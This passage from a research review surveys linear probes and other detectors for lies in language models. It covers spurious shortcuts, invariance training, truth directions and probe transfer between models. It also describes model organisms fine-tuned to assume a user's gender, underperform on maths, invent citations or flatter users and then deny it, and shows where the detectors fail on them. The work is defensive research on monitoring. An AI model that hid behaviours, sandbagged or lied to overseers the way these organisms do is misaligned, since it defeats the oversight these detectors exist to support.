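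The persona conversations are also all single-turn. Lampinen and colleagues tried a similar fix by adding "opposite day" examples to their training data, but the direction they found still reversed during longer conversations. Nobody has reported whether the new probe would also fail in longer conversations.

### Training on varied styles

A feature can also disrupt a probe without having been correlated with the label in training. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes on Google's Gemma 3 models had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on plainly worded data, but that their performance fell sharply when the style changed. The training examples paired factual questions with system prompts that called for honest or false answers. The tests used eight styles, including pirate talk, poetry and sarcasm. New probes were then trained with four of the styles added to the data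 and tested on the other four.

| Training data | Test styles | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | All eight | 0.759 | 0.485 |
| Plain wording and four styles | The same four | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Plain wording and four styles | The other four | 0.979 | 0.983 |

The plain training data did not vary in style, so training did not penalize the probe for using directions along which style also shifts the activations. When honest and deceptive examples appear in several styles, using those directions lowers accuracy. The near-perfect scores on unseen styles suggest that training on a few styles can be enough to cover many, at least when the styles all reword the same material. The scores also show that the larger model did worse with plain training data because the data was narrow, not because of the model's size.

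However, the system prompt still reveals the label in every style. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* estimates that 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive may not be deceptive, because the model sometimes answered correctly despite the prompt. The probes still separated the two groups almost perfectly, as expected if they were detecting the instruction. Varying the style makes such a detector less sensitive to wording, but it can still rely on the instruction.

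### Controls in a large dataset

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) builds similar controls into a training set of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. About three quarters of the transcripts are conversations from existing datasets with an added follow-up question about the conversation, such as "Did you answer accurately?" The label depends on whether the reply to that question is true.

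| First answer | Reply to the follow-up | Label |
|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | Honest |
| True | No | Lie |
| False | Yes | Lie |
| False | No | Honest |

If the four combinations are equally common, neither the first answer nor the word "Yes" predicts the label on its own. A linear probe cannot predict it from both features together either, because no weighted sum of them separates the lies from the honest replies. The probe can succeed only if the subject model's activations already represent whether the reply is true. A more complex probe could compute this from the two features.

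Hollinsworth and colleagues also balanced the labels and controlled for length and the number of messages. They added off-policy examples to the sources with on-policy lies so that a probe could not use the origin of the text as a shortcut.

A further control when using the probe is to insert "Yes" and then "No" as the reply to the same follow-up question and take the difference between the two probe scores. If a villainous persona adds 3 to both scores, the 3 cancels. An effect that differs between the two replies does not cancel, so the method gives no protection if the context reverses how the model encodes truth.

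In one test, AI agents had to complete an ordinary task while secretly pursuing another. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor that could not see the agents' reasoning. Steps taken before an agent began its secret task counted as negatives, even though the agent already had the instruction to pursue it, so a probe that detected only the instruction would have wrongly flagged those steps.

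Another test used false answers that models developed in China give to politically sensitive questions without being prompted to lie. All four types of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest.

Detection of the secret tasks kept improving as the training set, drawn equally from each source, grew from 3,000 to 153,000 examples. By contrast, adding more instructed deception did not improve transfer in Goyal and colleagues' tests, so extra examples may help more when they come from many sources. But the first experiment varied only the amount of data, so it does not show how much the controls contributed.

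### Reversed data compared with an invariance penalty

To build reversed data, a developer must identify the spurious feature and produce labelled examples in which its usual correlation with truth is reversed. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) needs only environment labels, but the feature's relation to the truth label must differ between environments in a way the IRM penalty can detect.

Ordinary training may be enough when a reversed environment is available, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's separate results for each hidden environment of Colored MNIST show. The percentages in the first two columns are the rates at which colour and label disagree, and the settings were chosen using held-out training examples.

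| Training environments | Hidden environment | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 90% | 10% | 72.7% | 72.0% |
| 10% and 90% | 20% | 73.2% | 73.2% |
| 10% and 20% | 90% | 10.0% | 10.1% |

In the first two rows, colour disagrees with the label in about half the pooled training images, so it is almost useless for predicting the label. Both methods come close to the 75% that shape allows. Following colour in the hidden environments would have scored 90% and 80%, so both methods had evidently learned to ignore it. In the last row, both follow colour and fail.

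Adding more environments like those in the last row would not help ordinary training. If colour is wrong 10% to 20% of the time in each of them, it remains a better guide than shape, which is wrong 25% of the time. But suppose colour is wrong in 15% of the existing images and a developer adds images from an environment where it is wrong in 90%. If the new images make up a share s of the total, colour is wrong in

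0.15(1 − s) + 0.90s

of the pooled data. This exceeds 25% once s is above 0.13. From then on, the most accurate classifier follows shape whenever shape and colour disagree. A modest number of reversed examples can therefore do what any number of similar environments could not.

The training data must include enough examples in which the shortcut fails. In Karlekar and colleagues' refusal experiment, the shortcut failed in only 5% of the training examples, and both logistic regression and the invariance penalties still relied on it. Von Klinski and colleagues made the shortcut fail in a third of their training examples.

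IRM is more useful when a feature's strength varies but nobody can obtain examples in which it reverses. Arjovsky and colleagues designed Colored MNIST to represent this situation. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings using examples from the reversed environment, IRM reached 65.2% accuracy there and ordinary training reached 30.0%. A developer could build a small reversed dataset to set the strength of IRM's penalty. But ordinary training reached about 73% when its training data included a reversed environment, so a developer who can produce enough reversed examples would probably gain more by training on them.

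## Studies of whether models encode truth in one direction

Reversed examples and an invariance penalty can help a probe only if some combination of the activations tracks the label in every setting. Most research on whether such a combination exists concerns truth rather than deception, and tests whether one direction separates true statements from false ones across topics, wordings and tasks. In capable models, one direction often does this for simple facts, but the evidence is much weaker for harder statements and for some kinds of lie.

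### Truth directions and the negation failure

Marks and Tegmark gave the best-known evidence for a shared direction. They fed simple true and false statements to Llama-2 models and projected the activations onto the two directions along which the activations varied most. In the two larger models, true and false statements on each topic separated visibly, although the projection used no labels. They also trained probes on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". These probes correctly classified over 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

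True statements about Spanish words are also much more probable as text than false ones, so a probe that detected only probability would do well on them too. Marks and Tegmark therefore trained other probes to separate probable from improbable text. Those probes did worse than chance on some datasets where false statements are usually more probable than true ones, so the activations must carry information about truth beyond the text's probability.

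Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, found that truth probes can fail on simple negations. They trained small neural networks as probes on the activations of LLaMA 30B, using statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies. The networks did well on new subjects, but five of the six scored below chance when the test statements contained a negation, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

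Adding 550 negated statements about companies to the training data still left accuracy on negated scientific facts poor. This may be because the negated statements made up only about 3% of the training data. But Levinstein and Herrmann also object more generally that researchers can train only on statements whose truth they can label with confidence, and in such data "true" coincides with "true and commonly believed" and "true and easy to verify online". Tests on similar data cannot distinguish these properties, which differ when a model lies about something only it knows.

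### The two-dimensional account

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the negation failure with two directions. Along the general truth direction, t_G, true statements lie on one side and false ones on the other, whether or not they contain a negation. Along the polarity-dependent direction, t_P, the sides swap when a statement is negated. In simplified form, the activation is

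h = τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P,

where τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one.

Suppose t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 2). The difference of means points along (1, 2) when computed on affirmative statements alone, and along (1, 0) when computed on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements.

| Statement | Activation | Score, trained on affirmative only | Score, trained on both |
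|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The first probe gets every affirmative statement right and every negated one wrong. If we treat the two kinds of statement as environments, the first coordinate is an invariant predictor of truth, and the second is a spurious feature whose relation to truth reverses between environments. In CARE's terms, t_G is the shared direction and the residuals are t_P and −t_P. Pooled training is enough to find t_G here, provided the data includes enough negations. When more than 62.5% of the statements are affirmative, the difference of means still ranks false negated statements above true ones.

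A classifier built on this account learned from simple affirmative and negated statements. According to a summary of *Truth is Universal*, it classified 95% of answers correctly in scenarios where LLaMA3-8B itself produced the lies, compared with 79% for logistic regression. A reader of that summary asked whether t_G might combine several features, such as one that reverses in French text. Bürger and colleagues replied that they couldn't rule this out, because nobody can test every possible shift. If the reader is right, French text could cause the same failure that negation did.

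### How the directions change between layers

The lengths of t_G and t_P determine how a probe trained only on affirmative statements fails. In the example, a true negated statement scores |t_G|² − |t_P|². t_G has length 1 throughout the table.

| Length of t_P | Score of a true negated statement | Cosine between affirmative and negated truth directions | Result on negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|
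| 2 | −3 | −0.6 | Reversed |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Chance |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.6 | Correct |

Marks and Tegmark saw this sequence within a single model, LLaMA-2-13B. In its early layers, the direction separating true from false statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions were orthogonal further into the model and aligned in still later layers.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) measured how much of the variation related to truth t_P and t_G account for at different layers of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each accounted for about 33%, and in the middle layers t_G accounted for more than t_P. A probe trained on affirmative statements had an AUROC near 0 on their negations in layers 4 to 10 but worked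 well on them in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional account describes a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property.

The choice of layer can't explain every failure, since Levinstein and Herrmann used some of the last layers of their model. The model matters too. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes beat chance on none of the topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-3.1-8B and all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. A probe can beat chance and still make many errors. The 8B results might also have been better at a later layer, because Bao and colleagues probed that model at layer 12, where the two directions are about equally strong.

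They also checked whether the truth direction could be an artifact of the probes. On a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 on the trained model. The direction therefore comes from the model's training.

### Added instructions and harder statements

Adding a short instruction before a statement can change the truth direction that a probe finds. Poulis and colleagues compared probes trained on plain statements with probes trained on the same statements preceded by the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two directions were almost orthogonal, and the plain-statement probes did much worse on the versions with the question at some layers. But different wordings of the instruction produced closely aligned directions.

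The instruction to judge correctness also improved some transfers. Probes trained on arithmetic with two operations, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", transferred only weakly to facts about cities when the model saw plain statements. With the instruction, their mean AUROC on those facts rose to 0.96. An operator could use this effect by appending the same question to every transcript before reading the activations, much as Hollinsworth and colleagues do with their follow-up questions.

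Statements that require counting remained a problem. One example is "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five. One trained on lists of five reached 0.82, so the activations contained a usable signal that the first probe had missed. The harder statements were also longer, so difficulty may not be the only cause of the first probe's low score. A probe trained on simple facts might also miss an agent's false claim about how many of its tests passed, since that is a claim about a count.

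### Separate directions for separate tasks

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* makes the strongest case against a common direction. The researchers collected a model's own answers to seven sets of questions, including trivia, biology and mathematics, and trained a probe on each set to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and most transferred poorly. The exceptions included the probes for two trivia datasets, which had a cosine similarity above 0.7. Most pairs of sparse probes, which were forced to use few coordinates, shared less than 15% of them. Neither training a probe on six of the tasks nor taking the best weighted sum of the six separate probes produced a good probe for the seventh.

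*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports even lower similarities. Across three question sets and five models, no pair of correctness directions had a cosine above 0.31.

Both papers label answers as correct or incorrect, and an incorrect answer is usually an honest mistake rather than a lie. The signs of an arithmetic error may well differ from those of a misremembered name. These results are therefore weaker evidence against a common signal for lying than against a common signal for error.

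Low cosines are also weaker evidence than they appear. A cosine of 0.5 is far from orthogonal in a space of 3,584 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. And two probes can point in very different directions yet rank the same examples almost identically, because activations vary much more along some directions than others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* therefore proposes a weighted cosine,

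w_A·Σw_B / √((w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B)),

where w_A and w_B are the weights of the two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Suppose the weights are (1, 3) and (1, −3), and the activations have a variance of 100 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, with no correlation between them. The ordinary cosine is −0.8, but the weighted cosine is 0.83.

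Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. A strong relationship is expected when a probe trained on the target data is nearly perfect, because any probe whose scores correlate with it must also do well. Al Zami and colleagues make a similar point, and in their data the weighted cosine explained 67%. A developer can't use the weighted cosine to predict transfer to a new kind of lie, because calculating it requires a probe trained on that kind.

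### General and specific directions together

The spectrum hypothesis holds that a model has both general truth directions and specific ones, along with others that work for only some domains. To look for them in Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers used five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) along with several kinds of lie:

1. They trained a probe on all the domains together, removed its direction from the activations and trained another, repeating this to get five mutually orthogonal directions.
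2. They removed those five, along with directions that only some of the domains shared.
3. They trained new probes on what was left, one domain at a time.

The first general direction was between 85% and 100% accurate in every domain, and the other four also did well across domains. The probes from the last step were accurate in their own domain but close to chance elsewhere. Since the five general directions are orthogonal, finding two orthogonal probes does not show that the model encodes truth differently in the two settings.

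Sycophantic lies were among the hardest for probes trained on other domains to detect. The training that turns a base model into a chat assistant seems to contribute to this. Probes trained on the other kinds of truth except ethics had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of Llama 70B and 0.62 in the chat version.

A probe that works in every training task may not rely on any feature the tasks share. Suppose true statements in three tasks have activations (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and false statements have the opposite activations. A probe trained on the first two tasks can use the weights (1, 1, 0). It scores every true statement 1 and every false one −1 in both tasks, but it scores everything 0 in the third. An invariance penalty would not rule out this probe, because its score has the same relation to the label in both training tasks.

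The seven question-answering tasks fit this pattern. One probe trained on all of them worked almost as well as a separate probe for each task, and so did the sum of the seven separate probes. The five kinds of truth in the spectrum study do not fit it, because a probe trained on any one of them transferred well to the other four. For sycophantic lies, the joint probe's success is compatible with either explanation. The paper suggests that its general directions may be sums of specific ones.

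Training on more tasks might still expose a common signal. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used more than 40 datasets. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on new tasks, while probes trained on the larger collection transferred reliably. This doesn't settle the question either, because the larger collection may simply have included tasks close to the new ones.

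### Restricting a probe to a subspace

If a common signal exists but ordinary training gives it the wrong weight, a developer could limit the probe to the subspace of the activations that contains it. Yoo and Skapars searched for such a subspace among the first 100 principal components of their role-play data. They started with no components and repeatedly added whichever one most improved the AUROC on the target task, refitting the probe on role-play data each time. They stopped when no component raised the AUROC by more than 0.001.

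The search selected 8 to 15 components on average, depending on the target, and the resulting probes performed nearly as well as probes trained on the target data. But there are about 2.5 × 10^17 ways to choose 15 components from 100, and without the target labels that guided the search, a developer would not know which combination works.

Choosing components by simple rules did not work. Keeping the components with the largest weights in the role-play probe worked no better than using the full activations. Keeping the components that mattered most to a probe trained on the target task gave an AUROC below 0.5 on sandbagging, because weights fitted to role-play data did not suit those components.

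The language-model judge was more successful. For each component, Yoo and Skapars gave the judge the eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring role-play examples and asked it to describe how the two groups differed. The judge then rated from 1 to 10 how well that difference would carry over to other settings. No component was rated above 6, and Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 that were rated 6 in each of two runs. Those 19 recovered most of the search's gain on the insider-trading report but only a quarter of it on sandbagging. The study covered one layer of one small model, so it isn't clear how often a judge would do this well.

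In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) built the subspace without lie-detection data. They had Llama 3.2 3B answer questions as eight deceptive characters (such as a cover-up operator), seven honest ones (such as a fact checker), and the default assistant. They averaged the activations for each character and found the principal components of these averages. They then trained probes to detect lies using only each example's positions along the first three components. On most pairs of training and test datasets, these probes transferred better than probes trained on full activations, and the gains were largest where the full-activation probes transferred poorly.

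Using only three coordinates would also make invariance training far more practical. If one of them is invariant, Rosenfeld and colleagues' threshold for the number of training environments falls to three. Mahadik and Skapars did not try invariance training and used ordinary logistic regression.

The advantage did not carry over when Al Zami and colleagues rebuilt the method for Llama 3.3 70B. Probes on the first three components had a mean AUROC of 0.639 on other kinds of lie, lower than probes on full activations. Subtracting the average honest character from the average deceptive one worked better. The team also added ten characters, four who deny knowing things they know and six honest counterparts.

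| Detector | AUROC on other kinds of lie | Same, without the knowledge-report dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on full activations, one training dataset | 0.732 | 0.758 |
| Deceptive minus honest characters | 0.832 | 0.880 |
| The same, with ten added characters | 0.916 | 0.917 |
| Sycophantic minus non-sycophantic characters | 0.663 | 0.936 |

The last row makes it doubtful that these directions measure deception. With the knowledge-report dataset excluded, the best detector came from contrasting characters such as a flatterer and a critic, none of whom is deceptive. On the knowledge-report dataset, the other contrasts mainly tracked the wording of the reply. When the replies were identical, the version with ten added characters had an AUROC of 0.721, within the range of random directions.

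The method also failed on Qwen2.5 72B, where the expanded contrast scored 0.453 and ordinary probes 0.559. Qwen had stayed fully in role in only 28% of its answers. Al Zami and colleagues raised this to 69% by changing the prompts, but the expanded contrast still did worse than the ordinary probes.

To detect false denials of knowledge, they instead built a direction that separates questions the model can answer from questions it can't. They took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, wrote the same "I do not know" reply after each, and subtracted the second group's average activation from the first's. A false denial should resemble the first group, because the model could have answered the question. The table shows how well this direction separated lies from honest denials with the same or nearly the same wording.

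| Subject model | AUROC | Upper end of random range |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.585 | 0.622 |

Differences between the questions may again explain part of these scores, and the Gemma test had only 34 lies. On Gemma's instructed lies, the same direction had an AUROC of 0.277. A signal that helps detect one kind of lie can therefore give wrong results on another.

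### Whether the model uses the direction

A direction can separate true from false statements on every test set without playing any part in how the model produces its answers. Such a direction could stop separating them in a new setting even if the model's behaviour stayed the same. To test whether a direction plays a part, researchers change the activations along it and see whether the output changes.

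Marks and Tegmark asked the model to label statements about Spanish words TRUE or FALSE. For false statements, they added the truth direction to the activations at the end of the statement. In the table, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it did true ones.

| Training data for the direction | Logistic regression, 13B | Difference of means, 13B | Logistic regression, 70B | Difference of means, 70B |
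|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

The two methods produced probes that classified these statements about equally well, but their directions had very different effects on the 13B model, which accuracy alone would not have revealed. The last row also makes it less clear that the model uses truth itself. A direction learned from likely and unlikely text changed the answers almost as much, probably because truth and probability are strongly correlated in statements about Spanish words.

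In the spectrum study, the general direction worked well for detection but poorly for steering the model. The researchers shifted the activations of Llama 8B while it compared correct and incorrect answers to factual questions. Specific directions increased its preference for the correct answer by an average of 0.05 in log probability, while the general direction reduced it by 0.07. These effects are small, and a test of factual questions favours directions learned from facts. The paper suggests that general directions may be enough for monitoring even if they can't control the model.

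A direction that changes a model's output does not necessarily represent deception. When Al Zami and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 70B along their expanded character contrast, the share of answers that revealed an unfavourable fact fell from 0.48 to 0.20. The model also began to speak like the deceptive characters, so steering may have changed its style first and its honesty only as a result.

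## Tests across models, and on models trained to deceive

A probe is a list of weights on one model's activations, so it stops working when a developer replaces the model, even if the new model encodes deception just as clearly. The developer can fit a new probe with the same method, adapt the old one to the new model's activations, or switch to a text-only classifier. New probes work fairly well when a model is instructed to lie, but much less well on models that researchers have trained to lie.

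### Why a probe cannot be copied

A probe trained on one model often can't be applied to another because their activations have different lengths. Qwen3-4B computes 2,560 numbers per token at each layer, while Llama 3.1 8B computes 4,096. Equal lengths don't solve the problem, because training gives each model its own axes. Suppose model B encodes everything as model A does, but rotated by a quarter turn, so that (x, y) in A becomes (−y, x) in B. In A, a probe with weights (1, 0) gives a lie with activation (2, 0.5) a score of 2. In B, the same lie has activation (−0.5, 2), and the copied probe gives it a score of −0.5. The correct weights for B are (0, 1), which give a score of 2.

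In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) copied probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same number of layers and activation vectors of the same length. The copied probes performed at chance.

Refitting the probe on the new model is the simplest solution if the developer still has the labelled training texts. If those texts were the old model's own lies, they are off-policy for the new model, and the developer may have to collect lies again. A text classifier doesn't depend on the axes of a model's activation space, but it can pick up the model's writing style.

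### Translating a probe

To translate a probe, researchers run both models on the same ordinary text and fit a linear map between the two sets of activations, without any labels. Suppose the map from B to A is h_A ≈ M·h_B + c. The old probe's score is then

w_A·h_A ≈ (Mᵀw_A)·h_B + w_A·c,

so the translated probe has weights Mᵀw_A. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), which uses this rule, points out that a translated direction will fail in the new model if the map does not link the directions that the two models use for the concept.

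In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) restricted the map to a rotation and fitted it on 600 unlabelled sentences. The table gives the AUROC of difference-of-means probes across all 12 source-target pairings of four models.

| What the probe predicts | Trained on the target model | Translated from another model |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a request is unsafe | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Whether a statement is true | 0.87 | 0.82 |
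| Whether the model will give in to a user's opinion | 0.78 | 0.71 |

Logistic regression lost more on the last task, falling from 0.82 to 0.62. Different models often give in on different prompts, so a prompt's label can change with the model. On prompts where the user's opinion opposed the model's answer, these label differences explained almost all of the loss for difference of means. Over all 300 prompts they explained 31%, and the rest came from the probe's direction. These probes read the end of the prompt, before the model has answered. A lie detector that reads the finished answer should be less affected by label differences, because the model has already lied or told the truth.

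More flexible maps matched the neutral sentences better but produced worse probes. Across all 30 pairings of six models, the rotation had a median AUROC of 0.88 on four tasks, while the alternatives had 0.81 to 0.85. Fitting the flexible maps to reduce average error shrinks directions along which neutral text varies little, and those directions carry part of the signal a probe needs. This could matter a lot for deception, since neutral text contains few lies. Fitting the rotation on unlabelled text from the target task raised the AUROC to 0.90.

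Bakker and Louizos describe each activation by its angles to the activations of 300 to 600 reference texts, instead of fitting a map between models. Every model reads the same texts, so a probe trained on these angles can run on any model. When transferred to a new model, probes kept on average at least 85% of the amount by which their AUROC exceeded 0.5. One probe, trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to predict correct answers to exam questions, scored 0.948 on a Llama model with 70 billion. A probe trained on the larger model scored 0.960.

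Some transfers failed completely. A probe trained on another model to predict whether it would solve a maths problem scored 0.52 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, although a probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B's own activations scored 0.79. Those activations did contain the information, but the transferred probe's decision rule could not extract it. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), probes moved between two small models worked reasonably well except on datasets about code and language, and retraining them on the same features restored their accuracy.

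Translating a probe saves only a little labelling. For judging whether statements are true, Alpman and Altun found that a translated probe was equivalent to about 21 labelled examples from the target model, and they recommend retraining whenever the original texts are available. Of these experiments, only the test in *Rift* involves lies, with probes moved between role-play lies and a bluffing game.

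### After a model is fine-tuned

Fine-tuning doesn't change the number of values in a model's activation vectors, so an old probe still runs and produces scores. Duan's *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reports that probes mostly survived quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, but that fine-tuning often made them unreliable. The signal usually survived but no longer lay along the probe's direction. Realigning the activations without labels sometimes fixed this. Operators can't detect the failure from the scores alone, so they have to retest each probe after fine-tuning.

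If a model has learned to answer falsely only in certain contexts, even a refitted probe may track the model's answer instead of the correct one. In the other contexts the two answers are the same, so a probe trained there could be tracking either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes earlier work on such models, in which probes on the middle layers usually still predicted the correct answer when the model answered falsely, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the output. Correctly labelled examples from the contexts where the model answers falsely can distinguish tracking the correct answer from tracking the output.

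### The Did-You-Lie probe

Cooney and colleagues retrained every trainable detector for each subject model, so mismatched axes cannot explain their results. They compared four detectors:

- the Apollo probe, trained on contrasting instructions
- the Did-You-Lie probe, a new design that reads the model's reply to a follow-up question
- a classifier that asks 50 unrelated yes/no questions after an answer and uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no"
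- the GPT-5.5 Pro judge, which can read the subject model's written reasoning.

The Did-You-Lie probe was trained using questions about which country a famous city is in. The system prompt told each model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then stand by the lie. The training set includes only questions that the model answered correctly without such instructions. After answering, the model was asked whether it had lied in its last message, and the probe reads the activation at its "yes" or "no". A "no" can follow an honest answer or a lie, so that word alone does not show whether the model lied.

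The first test used trivia questions with 64 system prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying, for reasons such as pressure, role-play or a direct order. The subject models ranged from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Across 31 of them, all four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. The trend was noisy. For example, Did-You-Lie had a balanced accuracy of 0.73 on Kimi K2.6, the most capable model in the test, compared with 0.93 on the smaller Qwen 3.5 27B.

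The judge's accuracy depended heavily on whether it could read the model's reasoning. It scored 0.98 on Kimi K2.6 but 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B, which does not write out its reasoning before answering. The Apollo probe scored 0.84 on both.

### Models trained to lie

The second test used 13 model organisms built from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each has one of seven hidden behaviours and denies it when asked. The behaviours are assuming the user is male, assuming the user is female, deliberately underperforming on maths questions in English, inventing academic citations, promoting itself, steering users away from harming animals, and flattering users who seem to work at Anthropic. Two models and seven behaviours give 14 possible combinations, but one did not lie consistently enough to include.

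Cooney and colleagues made each organism in five steps:

1. They wrote a system prompt describing the behaviour and the denial.
2. Claude wrote about 2,000 questions, some of which should trigger the behaviour.
3. The base model answered them under the system prompt.
4. GPT-5.5 lightly edited the answers and reasoning to make them more consistent.
5. They removed the system prompt and fine-tuned the base model on the results.

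They kept a conversation for testing only if the model's reasoning showed the hidden belief. This reasoning is weak evidence of the belief by itself, because training had taught the models what to write there. They also set tasks unlike those in training, in which the belief matters but nobody asks about it, such as a translation whose verb endings depend on the user's gender. The gender organisms acted on the belief in 60% of cases for Qwen 3.5 and 78% for Qwen 3.6. On 94% of new maths questions, including one disguised as a hedge-fund interview puzzle, the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming.

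The table gives median scores on the prompted lies and on the organisms.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the organisms. Did-You-Lie had scored 0.93 and 0.88 on the two base models with prompted lies, so it fell further than its median alone shows. The two probes have the same AUROC on the organisms, which suggests that Did-You-Lie's advantage there comes mainly from a better threshold.

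A further experiment separates the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of the behaviour. Cooney and colleagues gave the unmodified Qwen 3.5 27B the system prompts used to create the gender organisms. The Apollo probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.50, so it fails on this kind of lie whether the lie comes from a prompt or from training. Did-You-Lie scored 0.85, so its failure on the trained versions is probably due to the fine-tuning, even though a new probe had been fitted to each organism. The lies in the probe's training data still came from instructions, while the organisms lie without being told to.

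The model organisms' reasoning also contradicts their answers, which may make probes less reliable. *The Truth Was Never Gone* mentions an earlier study in which probes trained on instructed lies worked on one model fine-tuned to deceive but failed on another whose reasoning did not match its final answer.

Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's score is partly an artefact of how they chose the conversations. They selected ones in which the reasoning revealed the belief, and the judge reads the reasoning. The score is therefore little evidence of how well the judge would do on a model that also hides its beliefs in its reasoning.

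Al Zami and colleagues tested label-free directions on different model organisms, which Kretschmar and colleagues made for Liars' Bench and which also deny knowing the user's gender. Their direction for detecting false denials of knowledge beat the range of random directions by a few hundredths on Llama, but not on Mistral. They also ran the base model on the fine-tuned model's transcripts. Because the text is the same in both cases, a detector that separates lies from honest answers only in the fine-tuned model's activations is responding to that model's internal state.

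### Using models as environments

Cooney and colleagues suggest training detectors on a varied collection of model organisms. In invariance training terms, each organism would be an environment. Organisms built from the same base model have activation vectors with the same number of dimensions, so one probe could be trained on all of them without a map between their activation spaces, provided fine-tuning has not moved the signal too far.

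A detector may learn to recognise which model wrote a text instead of whether the model is misbehaving. This happened to Lin and colleagues' sandbagging detectors, whose catch rate fell from 89% with texts from a mixture of models to 2% with texts from a single model. The detectors could also tell two models' honest texts apart, which confirms that they had learned the models' writing styles.

An invariance penalty would not necessarily remove this shortcut. If two models lie in 90% of their training examples and two others in 10%, a classifier that only recognizes the model is 90% accurate and can avoid the IRM and V-REx penalties, as the prompt-style shortcut did in Karlekar and colleagues' refusal task. If every model lies in half of its examples, the same classifier is only 50% accurate. The training data therefore needs to include both lies and honest answers from each model, preferably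 in equal numbers.

Even when the models are balanced, a detector can still use the topic as a shortcut. The gender organisms lie about the user's gender and answer honestly about the user's age or hair colour, so the topic of the question predicts the label within each organism. Researchers can avoid this by putting the same questions to all four organisms with other behaviours and balancing the labels, so that neither the topic nor the model alone predicts a lie. For example, a question about invented citations should draw a lie from the organism that invents them and an honest answer from the one that promotes itself.

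Thirteen organisms are also few, because under Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem they could rule out at most 12 spurious dimensions. These 13 probably rule out fewer, since they share one training recipe and two closely related base models. Anything the recipe adds to every lie, such as a rehearsed denial, would look invariant across all 13.

Alpman and Altun come close to testing models as environments, though on tasks other than lying. They translated difference-of-means probes from several model families into a target model's coordinates and averaged them. On true and false statements, averaging raised the median AUROC from 0.81 for a single source to 0.82, compared with 0.87 for a probe trained on the target. Ordinary logistic regression on data pooled from the source models reached 0.85 on that task but did worse than averaging on two others. Adding a second family helped more than adding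 a third.

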